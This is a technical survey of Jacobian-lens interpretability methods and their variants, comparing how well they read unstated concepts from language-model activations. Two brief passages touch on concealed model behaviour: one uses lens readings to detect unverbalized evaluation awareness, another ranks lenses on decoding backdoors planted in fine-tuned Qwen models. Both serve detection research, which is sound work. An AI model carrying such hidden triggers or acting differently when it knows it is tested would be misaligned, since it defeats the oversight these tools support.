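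A missing word in a J-lens readout is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. *R-lens* gives examples from real models, such as the token "Verona", where its modified lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5 while the J-lens ranks it below 1,000th. Both lenses are averages, but the R-lens treats normalisation factors and parts of the gates as constants during the backward pass. The information was evidently present, and a single matrix could recover it. The comparison doesn't show whether the terms that the R-lens omits cancelled the signal in the J-lens or added noise.

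Gurnee and colleagues report that Claude uses the length of the current line to decide where to break it without this information passing through the J-space. They take this as a sign that such automatic processing happens outside the set of concepts the model can report. The effect of line length may instead depend too much on context to survive averaging, since the same length calls for a line break in one document and not in another. In favour of their view, the information does appear in the J-space when a task requires the model to report it or reason with it, which suggests that the model then represents it in a different form. Measuring the magnitude and context coherence of the direction that encodes line length would help decide between the two explanations. A large magnitude with low coherence would point to cancellation.

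## How well does one averaged matrix perform?

In large models, the averaged Jacobian is a good readout of the middle layers and a useful but less reliable guide to interventions. It is a poor replacement for the later layers. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests on Claude. Tests on open models support much of it, but in GPT-2 the simpler logit lens did better.

### Finding an unstated word

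To name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, a model must first identify the planet as Mars, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer, "red". Gurnee and colleagues applied three lenses to a prompt of this kind and recorded each lens's top token at every layer. They number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the network's depth.

The J-lens ranked "color" first in the lower middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, because it is trained to predict the output.

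For a systematic comparison, the researchers assembled six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept. The sets cover two-step factual questions, word associations, prompts in other languages, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. A lens recovers a concept at $k$ if the concept is among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts it recovers. The overall score is the area under the curve of pass@k against $\log k$, scaled so that 1 means the concept always ranks first. For a single concept whose best rank is $r$, this works out as

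$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\log r}{\log K},$$

where $K$ is the largest $k$ tested and $r$ is at most $K$. If $K$ is 1,000, ranks of 1, 10 and 100 score 1, 0.67 and 0.33.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and associations, and substantial on the rest. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets the next token is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token has little chance of finding the concept.

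Counting a success at any layer favours a lens whose top words change with depth. The tuned lens repeats the same word at many layers, so it makes fewer distinct guesses. The score also doesn't penalise false positives, so a lens gets full credit for ranking "Mars" first at one layer even if its top words at other layers are irrelevant.

*The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, ran the same six sets on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model, with a lens computed from 100 prompts:

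| Task set | J-lens score | Logit lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Two-step questions | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Other languages | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Associations | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens did better than the logit lens on every set, although neither found much on the last two. Its advantage was largest at layer 17 of 24, where it ranked the concept higher in about 60 percent of cases.

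*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Neel Nanda wrote at Anthropic's request, reports a more mixed result. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia computed a lens for Qwen3.6-27B from 25 prompts and wrote new task sets. The results held up for other languages and misspellings but not for poetry or arithmetic. Nanda suggests that experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities may explain the failures. The tutorial reports a high score on order of operations in a far smaller model, which makes weaker abilities a less likely explanation for the arithmetic result, though the two tests used different prompts and scoring.

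*JLence*, an independent reimplementation of the lens, tested Gemma-2-9B on a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The J-lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25 of 42, six layers before the logit lens did. This doesn't show that the J-lens finds intermediate steps, because "Paris" is the answer, and Gurnee and colleagues criticize the tuned lens for showing the answer too early. The better evidence is that "France", the intermediate step, ranked second to fourth in the same layers.

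### Using the readout as a detector

When researchers check whether a particular concept is present, the result can depend heavily on which words they look for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens readings from just before a model's reply to predict whether the reply would contain a marker. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen reply with the marker had a higher reading than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Anthropic's word list had a median score of 0.531 over four benchmarks. A longer list had a median of 0.717, with scores ranging from 0.516 to 0.821 depending on the benchmark.

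A concept's absence from the readout is also hard to interpret. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) asked three models to think of an absent concept, and the lens ranked it no higher than comparable concepts. They conclude that the lens can't detect content that isn't influencing the next token, because such content contributes nothing to the Jacobian.

This would be true of a Jacobian computed for the current prompt. But the J-lens uses an average over other prompts, so a direction that often matters in those prompts remains readable even when the model isn't using it in the current one. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" was the top token in several layers. In Wang and Reid's own similar test on Qwen3.6-27B, the score was 0.38 when the model was asked to focus on a concept,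 compared with 0.07 in the control condition. Their negative result may just mean that the request didn't lead the models to represent the concept.

### Ablations and swaps

A lens can rank the right word first without having found the direction the model computes with. Gurnee and colleagues checked this with the same ablation test they used for the frozen-QK lens. On the two-step questions, removing J-lens vectors changed the model's output distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors. Here too, part of the difference may arise because removing J-lens vectors removes more of the activation.

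They also swapped one concept for another. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the lens vectors of the source and target concepts, and let $c_s$ and $c_t$ be the amounts of each that together best match the activation $h$. The swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else in the activation unchanged, which simplifies to

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

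The formula also explains why swaps tend to fail when the activation contains little of either concept, because $c_s - c_t$ is then close to zero and the swap does almost nothing. In a test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. The success rate was highest for countries, whose lens vectors were most strongly present beforehand, and low for number words, whose vectors were least present.

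To find out whether lens vectors carry the part of a concept that matters, the researchers derived concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activation before Claude's reply to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. In the test, Claude thought of an item from a category, such as a sport, and named it. A swap counted as successful if the new item entered the top five output tokens. The researchers scaled the interventions to the same size:

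| Vectors used for the swap | Success rate |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| Lens-aligned part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

The lens-aligned part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance, so its effect was large relative to that share. However, this test favours lens vectors because it measures how readily Claude says a word, and the lens defines its vectors in the same way. The two-step questions are a fairer test because the answer differs from the swapped word. On those questions, the lens-aligned part succeeded in 61 percent of trials and the remainder in 28 percent.

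When the researchers held the original concept's lens coordinates at their normal values, the remainder's success rate fell from 28 to 6 percent. They infer that the remainder works by changing those coordinates in later layers. But holding the coordinates fixed also preserves the signal for the original concept, and that signal alone could keep the answer from changing.

### Why a derivative doesn't guarantee a successful swap

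The averaged Jacobian describes the mean effect of a very small change, whereas a swap changes the activations in one particular prompt enough to alter the derivative itself. The researchers also repeat the swap at every token position and in several layers, so each swap after the first acts on activations that earlier swaps have changed.

Even a perfect prediction of the score for "ant" wouldn't explain why Claude answers "6". To give that answer, the later layers have to treat the new vector as representing an ant and retrieve the number of legs an ant has. The successful swaps are therefore evidence about how Claude uses these directions, which the derivative alone couldn't provide.

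A simpler explanation is that the vector for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8". In that case, swapping the intermediate concept should work at the same depth as swapping the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues found that the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent. But in Qwen3.6-27B, Nanda found that swapping the answer worked better throughout, so the simpler explanation could still hold for that model. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were linearly related.

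Nanda also expects errors in a lens vector to matter more for interventions than for readouts. If the vector has a cosine similarity of $\rho$ with the direction the model uses, ablating it removes only a fraction $\rho^2$ of the concept and adds an unrelated component of size $\rho\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. A similarity of $\rho = 0.7$ may be enough to rank the right word first, but ablation would leave about half the concept and add an unrelated component of about the same size.

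### Interventions on open models

Wang and Reid repeated the test with 192 swaps on Qwen3.6-27B, and 42 percent succeeded, close to the 40 percent for Claude. *JLence* swapped "France" for "China" in smaller models and changed the capital, language, continent and currency together. As a control, it applied the same swap to prompts about Germany, where it should have had no effect. The control worked in Qwen2.5-7B but failed in two other models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008, and in Gemma-2-9B, "Beijing" replaced "Berlin" with a probability of 0.72.

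Correlated lens vectors can cause this. If the vectors for France and Germany have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, and the vector for China is perpendicular to both, an activation with one unit of "Germany" has a coordinate of $\rho$ for "France". The swap then moves the activation towards "China" by $\rho$.

In a broader test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position, except those for words Claude was about to say. Removing them across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely affected tasks such as classifying sentiment.

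*JLence* found no such selectivity in Gemma-2-9B. Removing a fixed set of 40 lens directions reduced multi-step reasoning by 36 percent, compared with 32 percent for random directions. A fixed set may miss the directions that matter for a given prompt. Wang and Reid removed ten directions chosen separately for each activation in Qwen3.6-27B, and 64 percent of previously correct answers stayed correct, compared with 97 percent when they removed the directions of random tokens.

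### Predicting the model's output

A matrix that replaced the later layers would have to reproduce the model's next-token probabilities. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens did this best at every depth, and the J-lens did it worst through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues reply that the J-lens has a different purpose, and the tests with unstated words support them, but this isn't evidence that the matrix can replace the later layers.

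Wang and Reid measured the same weakness in Qwen3.6-27B. When they used the averaged Jacobian to map activations across the last 39 layers, the top token matched the model's own in only 2 percent of cases. Yet for a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the averaged Jacobian preserved the direction for "Italy" well enough to rank that token first, although the mapped vector's cosine similarity with the true final vector was only 0.19.

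The J-lens sometimes predicts better than the logit lens. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, *JLence* found that the J-lens's top token matched the model's in 10.7 percent of cases, compared with 2.7 percent for the logit lens. In the middle of Qwen3.6-27B, Wang and Reid found that the J-lens gave the correct next token an average probability of 0.019, compared with 0.003 for the logit lens. Both lenses are still far too inaccurate to replace the later layers.

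### The failed replication on GPT-2

An informal replication on GPT-2 found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 tested layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. The experimenter computed the J-lens from 30 text sequences, then measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 other prompts. At the one exception, the lenses were nearly tied, with ranks of 221 and 220. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens's median rank was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's median was between 1 and 43 at every tested layer.

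A programming error seems unlikely to be the cause. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity replaced the Jacobian, and its derivatives matched a direct numerical check. Using 150 sequences barely changed the result. Leaving out the first 32 positions, where activations are often unusually large, improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but the J-lens still lost at every layer.

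These ranks measure next-token prediction, which the J-lens also did badly at in Claude. They don't show whether it finds unstated concepts in GPT-2. A second test is more relevant to the lens's purpose, because it scored the words one to five tokens ahead. At layer 9 of the small model, the J-lens gave those words log-probabilities 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, which makes the probabilities lower by a factor of about 3,000 or more. This is evidence against the GPT-2 lens being a general guide to what the model will say soon. However, many upcoming tokens are function words, and a lens can miss those and still find the topic.

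On the future-token test, the gap in GPT-2 medium was 5.0 to 7.3 nats, smaller than in GPT-2 small at every distance, although the experimenter concluded that the gap grows with model size. The gap in GPT-2 medium also grew with the distance to the predicted word, which did not happen in GPT-2 small.

The replication also shows how word frequency can distort a score. Both lenses add the same fixed offset to the token scores, and this offset correlated at 0.66 with log word frequency. Subtracting it worsened the J-lens's median rank at the first layer from 2,759 to 40,992, which is worse than chance given GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. Keeping only the largest 1 percent of the matrix's entries made the J-lens outperform the other lens at seven of 11 layers, but its top tokens were then nearly all commas, spaces and other filler.

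Small size alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the J-lens recovered intermediate concepts better than the logit lens in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2. One could make a direct comparison by running the six sets of unstated concepts on GPT-2, using only questions it can answer.

### How the readout changes with depth

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses with one another and found four ranges of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

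| Layers | J-lens readout | Comparison with the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Mostly noise | Top tokens almost never agree |
| 38–58 | Intermediate concepts begin to appear | Vectors become similar, but top tokens usually differ |
| 62–92 | Intermediate concepts | Readouts become increasingly similar |
| Last few | Predicted next token | Nearly identical |

When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed the intermediate results in the correct order. Its top-ranked number was 21 at around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers.

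The noise in the first third has two possible explanations. Early layers may not yet have formed concepts that the model could put into words, or the concepts may be present but the average over so many later layers fails to recover them.

One experiment supports the idea that something changes in the model itself. The researchers mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and measured, without any lens, how close the activation was to each country. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it switched sharply from one country to the other. The J-lens also begins to work at about this layer, but the sharp switch doesn't show that earlier layers contain no nameable concepts.

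The R-lens finds some words in early layers that the J-lens misses, which is evidence for the other explanation. Both explanations could be partly right, because a layer may contain a few clear concepts while most are still forming.

### Transformers that repeat their layers

Looped transformers pass their activations through the same layers several times. This let Wang and Reid separate the effect of distance from the effect of how a model passes information between stages. They compared Qwen3.6-27B with two looped models, using 1,000 prompts per lens. Ouro-2.6B repeats its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 repeats a block of four layers, which they ran 16 times.

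In Ouro, a lens aimed at the final output showed mostly punctuation during the first three loops. With a separate lens aimed at the end of each loop, "Italy" appeared in the second loop of the boot riddle. The concept was already present by then, so the noisy readout in this model came from the lens.

Distance doesn't fully explain the failure. Mapping an activation from the second loop to the third lost "Italy", even though the mapped vector was closer to its target than in the successful Qwen case, with a cosine similarity of 0.31 to 0.45. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which requires the model to predict the next token at the end of every loop. Each loop therefore converts its results into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop converts them back in a nonlinear way that the average doesn't capture.

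Huginn has no such requirement, but each lens worked only for the one or two repetitions just before its target. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable at repetitions 2 and 3 with one lens and at 14 and 15 with another. Two matrices computed for different repetitions, but at the same distance from their targets, were almost interchangeable, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991.

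The same limits affected swaps. In Ouro, changing a concept in loops 2 to 4 produced the intended answer in 38 percent of trials, but changing it only in loop 2 did so in 21 percent. When the change in loop 2 alone failed, the intended answer's median rank went from 7 at the end of that loop to 44 by the end of loop 4. The original answer returned to first place because the later loops had recomputed it from the prompt.

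In Huginn, swaps succeeded in only 13 percent of trials, and intervening near the last lens's target worked exactly as well as intervening near the targets of the last three lenses. Huginn answered 44 percent of these questions correctly without intervention, so the low swap success rate partly reflects the model's limited ability. The models also differ in size and training, so it is hard to attribute their differences to looping alone.

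## Do better-chosen averages, or several maps, work better?

The standard J-lens averages over nearly every kind of context in a corpus. A narrower average can describe one kind of computation more accurately, and leaving out some contexts can make the readout cleaner. Either choice also changes the quantity the matrix estimates, which can account for part of a lens's higher score.

### One relation at a time

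The earliest of these methods also uses the narrowest average. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez and colleagues asked, for one relation at a time, whether a single linear map could take the model from the relation's subject (such as a person) to its object (such as the instrument they play).

To build the map, they choose a few reference subjects and put each into a prompt that expresses the relation. For subject $i$, let $s_i$ be the activation at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and let $f(s_i)$ be the final-layer vector at the position where the model predicts the object. The local Jacobian $J_i$ is the derivative of $f$ at $s_i$. For a new subject with activation $s$, the map estimates the final vector as

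$$\beta W s + b, \qquad W = \text{mean}_i\,J_i, \qquad b = \text{mean}_i\,[f(s_i) - \beta J_i s_i].$$

Here $b$ is the offset that the J-lens leaves out, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. Rearranging the terms shows why the factor is necessary:

$$\beta W s + b = \text{mean}_i\,f(s_i) + \beta\,\text{mean}_i\,[J_i(s - s_i)].$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the mean of the first-order approximations around the reference subjects. According to *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, the first term then dominates, and the map gives much the same object for every subject. Suppose the first term gives "Paris" a score of 5 and "Rome" 4, and for Italy the second term changes these by −0.3 and +0.4. "Paris" then ranks first, by 4.7 to 4.4, but setting $\beta = 2$ doubles the second term and puts "Rome" first, by 4.8 to 4.4.

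With a factor other than 1, the map no longer estimates the effect of a small change, but it can still give a better estimate for a large one. If the output is nearly flat around each country but switches from one capital to another in between, the slopes at the countries understate how much the output changes from one country to another.

The average covers many subjects, but only one relation and one target position. In the passport example, the text after "blue" determined whether a change to that word would matter. In prompts about capitals, the text after the country hardly varies, so the later heads attend to the same kind of information each time. This removes a major source of variation between local Jacobians.

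Hernandez and colleagues measured faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's. The maps consistently beat random guessing and predicted the model's behaviour on most relations. Simpler baselines performed poorly, which indicates that both the matrix and the offset are necessary. For company CEOs, no method exceeded 6 percent faithfulness, even though the model, GPT-J, correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies.

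*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability* found a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B with eight reference subjects per relation. Faithfulness was 87.5 percent for the capitals of countries and 7.5 percent for people's fathers. Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because the experimenters chose the layer and scaling factor for each relation using the same subjects they scored.

### An average for each type of entity

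*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability* argues that the spread depends more on the subject's activation than on how linearly the model computes each relation, because a linear map can extract an answer only if the activation already represents it prominently.

To test this, the paper introduces the entity lens, which averages Jacobians over entities of one type, such as countries or people. Every entity appears in the same neutral prompt, "{} is known for", so the lens has no information about any particular relation. The plain version multiplies the average Jacobian by the activation $s_e$ of the entity in question, just as the J-lens does. A contrastive version first subtracts each reference entity's activation:

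$$\text{mean}_i\,[J_i(s_e - s_i)] = \bar J s_e - \text{mean}_i\,[J_i s_i].$$

The last term is the same for every entity, so the two versions differ only by a fixed offset. This explains a problem the paper reports with the contrastive version. If the reference entities are all French, the offset contains a large "French" component, and subtracting it pushes "French" down the list even when the entity is a French person.

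Across 28 relations, the contrastive lens's ranking of the model's answers predicted how faithful the relation-specific maps were, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation was 0.78 after controlling for how many subjects share an answer and how common the answer tokens are. The lens also predicted faithfulness in six other models.

As a check that doesn't involve a lens, the experimenters had the model write freely about each subject and recorded whether the correct answer came up:

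| Relation | Answer appears in free text | Answer in the lens's top five |
|---|---|---|
| Country of a city | 96% | 71% |
| Sport of an athlete | 69% | 36% |
| University of a person | 32% | 0% |
| Capital of a country | 29% | 42% |
| Father of a person | 11% | 1% |

The lens tends to find the more common answers, though the relationship is weak. For universities, the relation-specific map was much more faithful than the entity lens predicted. The model's first answer token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always gave "University" would match the model 59 percent of the time without using any information about the person.

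These results help explain when a relation-specific average works, but they don't show that a narrower average makes a better lens for reading activations. A map for capitals turns "France" into "Paris" because it estimates the relation between countries and their capitals. Used as a lens, it has the same fault that Gurnee and colleagues found in the tuned lens, since it shows the answer instead of the intermediate concept. It would also give "Paris" for an activation from a sentence about French cooking. To choose a map for each task, researchers therefore need to know beforehand what the model is computing, which is often what they hoped to learn from the lens.

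### Keeping only the strongest position pairs

Yan and colleagues kept general text but computed lenses for Qwen3-8B from only the strongest position pairs, using the same 200 texts each time. A small fraction of the pairs has most of the Jacobian energy, so they reasoned that the rest mostly add noise.

Their score counts the combinations of layer and token position at which an unstated concept is among the lens's top ten words. They averaged it over the six kinds of task from Anthropic's paper:

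| Pairs in the average | All six tasks | Other languages | Order of operations | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 40.07 | 12.82 | 16.58 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.60 | 38.53 | 12.56 | 15.58 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 | 48.40 | 17.36 | 16.35 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.00 | 47.38 | 18.26 | 15.78 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 | 31.56 | 11.82 | 13.26 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 33.61 | 12.75 | 13.28 |
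| Different positions only | 15.02 | 30.44 | 6.24 | 16.75 |

Keeping the strongest 20 percent of the matrices raised the average score by 18 percent, but keeping only 1 percent lowered it by 12 percent. With so few matrices, the drop could come from sampling noise as well as from the loss of useful contexts. Selection didn't help with two-step questions. The best lens for those questions left out pairs in which the source and target are the same position, which fits the idea that an intermediate concept matters mainly to later tokens.

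The filtered matrix estimates the mean derivative among pairs with large derivatives, and this mean can differ from the overall mean, even in sign. Suppose a direction raises a token's score by 0.3 in 90 pairs and lowers it by 2 in another 10. The mean over all pairs is +0.07, but the mean over the strongest 10 is −2. A filtered lens therefore predicts the average effect of an intervention less reliably, even if it is a better readout.

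Some of the strongest pairs may also come from attention sinks. Yan and colleagues' score has no penalty for irrelevant words, and a lens scores higher if it repeats a concept at many positions. The improvement is promising, but the evidence for it comes from one model.

### The R-lens changes what is averaged

The R-lens, released in August 2026, keeps the ordinary corpus and all the usual position pairs but changes the backward pass. Its developers suspected that the J-lens is noisy in early layers because errors accumulate as the derivative passes back through the network. They borrowed three rules from relevance propagation:

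- Normalisation: treat the number that divides the activation as a constant.
- SiLU: treat the factor $\sigma(z)$ in $z\,\sigma(z)$ as a constant.
- Gated layers: where the gate multiplies the value, give each of the two half of the gradient.

According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses that includes both kinds, the forward pass is bit-for-bit identical. Each lens in the collection uses 25 prompts. In mixture-of-experts models, the R-lens also holds the routing weights constant and applies the three rules inside every expert. When such a model also has a shared expert, the developers multiplied that expert's output by a tunable constant and tried several values.

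Because of these rules, the R-lens no longer averages true derivatives. For a gated neuron with gate input $g$ and value $u$, the output is $\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$. The R-lens replaces its two derivatives as follows:

$$\text{SiLU}'(g)\,u \;\to\; \tfrac12\,\sigma(g)\,u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) \;\to\; \tfrac12\,\text{SiLU}(g).$$

With a gate input of 2 and a value of 1, the neuron's output is 1.76:

| | True derivative | R-lens |
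|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of the gate input | 1.09 | 0.44 |
| Coefficient of the value | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| Coefficients times inputs, added up | 3.94 | 1.76 |

Multiplying the true derivatives by the inputs gives more than twice the actual output, because the product rule counts the interaction between gate and value twice. The R-lens coefficients reproduce the output exactly, but they are worse than the true derivatives at predicting small changes. Raising the value by 0.1 raises the output by 0.176, while the R-lens coefficient implies an increase of 0.088.

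The lens formula multiplies a matrix by an entire activation and adds no offset, so it makes sense to use coefficients that account for whole outputs. But this advantage is exact only for a single neuron in a single prompt. The developers left attention unchanged, so the derivative of the attention pattern still contributes, and the lens then averages the results over other prompts.

The rule for gated layers could also help the R-lens in a simpler way, by giving less weight to long routes through the feed-forward layers, where errors are most likely to build up. The rule halves a signal each time it passes through the value input of a gated layer, so a route through three of these inputs in a row has an eighth of its usual weight, while a route that bypasses all three layers keeps its full weight. Halving the ordinary derivative of every feed-forward update, without the other rules, would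 show how much of the improvement comes from this reweighting.

### Words in the early layers

The developers tested the R-lens on five kinds of task similar to Anthropic's, in models with and without expert routing. They recorded how often the unstated concept was among the top ten words, averaged over layers. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest model of each type but beat the J-lens in all the others. The advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

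An average over all layers favours a lens that works in early layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead selects a range of layers for each model before looking at any task results. It bases the choice on the geometry of the J-lens and on its readouts of separate text. For Llama-3.3-70B, the range is layers 34 to 75 of 80. Comparing the R-lens and the J-lens within such a range would show whether the new rules also help where the J-lens already works.

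The difference can be large in the early layers. For a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at the token "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens shows it from layer 14. At the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens ranks "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never shows it at that token.

The developers conclude that early layers contain content that the model could put into words, and that the J-lens fails to find it. The examples support the second claim well, because the same activations give relevant words with one matrix and noise with the other. It is less certain that the model has already retrieved "Japan" by layer 2. The activation there still closely resembles the input token, and the matrix summarises all the later layers, which often turn "sushi" into "Japan", so the association could come from the matrix. Applying the lens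 to the token's embedding, before any layer has processed it, would help show whether it does. If "Japan" still ranked highly, the matrix would be supplying the link.

An ablation experiment gives some evidence that the early directions affect the model's answers. On 30 two-step questions, the developers removed the lens direction for the intermediate concept from the activation at the next-to-last token and compared accuracy. In nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. The two smaller models with expert routing were exceptions when the developers intervened only in the first half of the layers. Part of the difference could come from removing more of the activation, as in Anthropic's own ablations.

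### Weighting clusters of contexts

The J++ lens combines the R-lens's backward pass with a selective average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, and that the J-lens gives them the same weight as the others. Their method groups the activations at each layer into clusters and averages the Jacobians within each one. It then combines the cluster averages into one matrix per layer:

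$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the method uses questions with a known intermediate step, such as how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and adjusts the weights until the lens shows that step. It includes only questions the model answers correctly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also filter out spurious words after the readout.

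The ordinary average has the same form, with each weight equal to the cluster's share of the positions. If the new weights are all positive, the result is, up to scale, an average over a corpus with a different mix of contexts. A negative weight can't be interpreted this way, but it can remove an error that several clusters share. Suppose one cluster's matrix, applied to the activation for "sushi", gives "Japan" a score of 1 and a filler word a score of 2, and another cluster's matrix gives them 0.2 and 2. The mean of the two matrices gives "Japan" 0.6 and the filler word 2, so the filler word ranks first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second matrix from the first gives "Japan" 0.82 and the filler word 0.2, so "Japan" ranks first.

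Braun and colleagues use subtraction for a similar purpose without changing the averaged Jacobian. To find directions that express doubt, they average the J-lens vectors of words that express uncertainty and subtract the average for words that express certainty. This cancels anything the two groups share, including errors.

Choosing the weights from labelled questions makes the J++ lens partly a trained readout, like the tuned lens. But it has only eight adjustable numbers per layer, while a tuned lens has millions, so it has much less freedom to fit its training data. Its training also rewards reading out intermediate concepts instead of the final answer. Even so, testing it on questions like those used to choose its weights favours it, so results on other tasks are more informative.

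*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* compared several lenses on copies of Qwen3.5-4B that were fine-tuned to have backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. It used the lenses to turn the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights into words. The J++ lens ranked a word for the hidden behaviour higher than the J-lens did in 11 of 12 settings, and higher than the logit lens did in all 12. A relevant word was among the J++ lens's top ten in 11 settings. The J++ lens gave mixed results when used to decode differences between the original and fine-tuned models' activations.

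In most settings the J-lens had a better median rank than the logit lens on individual layers, but it rarely improved the ranking that combined all layers, because it promoted the same unrelated words in many of them. A lens that suppresses these recurring errors would gain most from combining layers. The J++ lens's advantage could come from the clusters, the relevance rules or both, but not from more data, since its matrices came from 64 prompts and the J-lens's from 300.

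### Noisy contexts or real differences?

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens in their tests. Because J++ uses the same backward pass as the R-lens, its advantage over the R-lens must come from the weighted clusters or the word filter. They also report that the learned weights mostly discard clusters with poor readouts, which suggests that the method works mainly by removing unhelpful contexts.

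The lens still couldn't adapt to differences between contexts, because it uses the clusters only to compute one matrix, which it applies to every activation. A cluster with poor readouts also isn't necessarily noisy. Its Jacobians might accurately describe contexts in which the model is handling punctuation or formatting. If so, discarding them would restrict the lens to contexts where the model uses concepts it can name.

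To benefit from real differences, a lens would have to keep the cluster matrices separate and choose one for each activation. The possible gain depends on how the variation between Jacobians divides up. If $K$ is a local Jacobian, $p_i$ the share of contexts in cluster $i$, and $J_i$ the average in that cluster, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert K-\bar J\rVert_F^2 = \underbrace{\sum_i p_i\lVert J_i-\bar J\rVert_F^2}_{\text{between clusters}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert K-J_i\rVert_F^2 \mid i\big]}_{\text{within clusters}}.$$

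Separate matrices remove only the first term. In the two-dimensional example from the introduction, the activations $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -3)$ are far apart, so they would fall into different clusters, and each would have the correct Jacobian. In the passport example, the activation at "blue" is identical in both versions of the prompt, so both would fall into the same cluster, however many clusters there were. Clusters of source activations can capture differences due to gates and normalisation at the source position, but not differences due to later text.

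Relation-specific maps do the reverse, fixing the text after the subject and letting the subject vary. Their high faithfulness for relations such as capitals shows that this can work very well. Averages for two kinds of text can differ by far more than sampling noise, as they did for the English and Chinese lenses that He and colleagues compared. But some of that difference was only in the language of the readout, so a separate lens for each language might not find more concepts.

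Separate maps also have practical drawbacks. Eight matrices for one layer of a model with 4,096 dimensions have 134 million entries in total, and each cluster average comes from only part of the data. Readouts would also be harder to compare. If two activations gave different words, the cause could be the activations or the change of matrix.

The most direct test would compare the J++ clusters combined into a single matrix with the same clusters kept as eight separate matrices, using the same backward pass and word filter for both. If the single matrix did as well, that would be good evidence that the gain comes from discarding unhelpful contexts. The test would also need a common measure, because existing results use different scores, such as the faithfulness of a relation map and the rank of a backdoor word. One candidate is WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for such lenses, which *the logit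 lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) recommends for its account of the tasks a lens should do well on.
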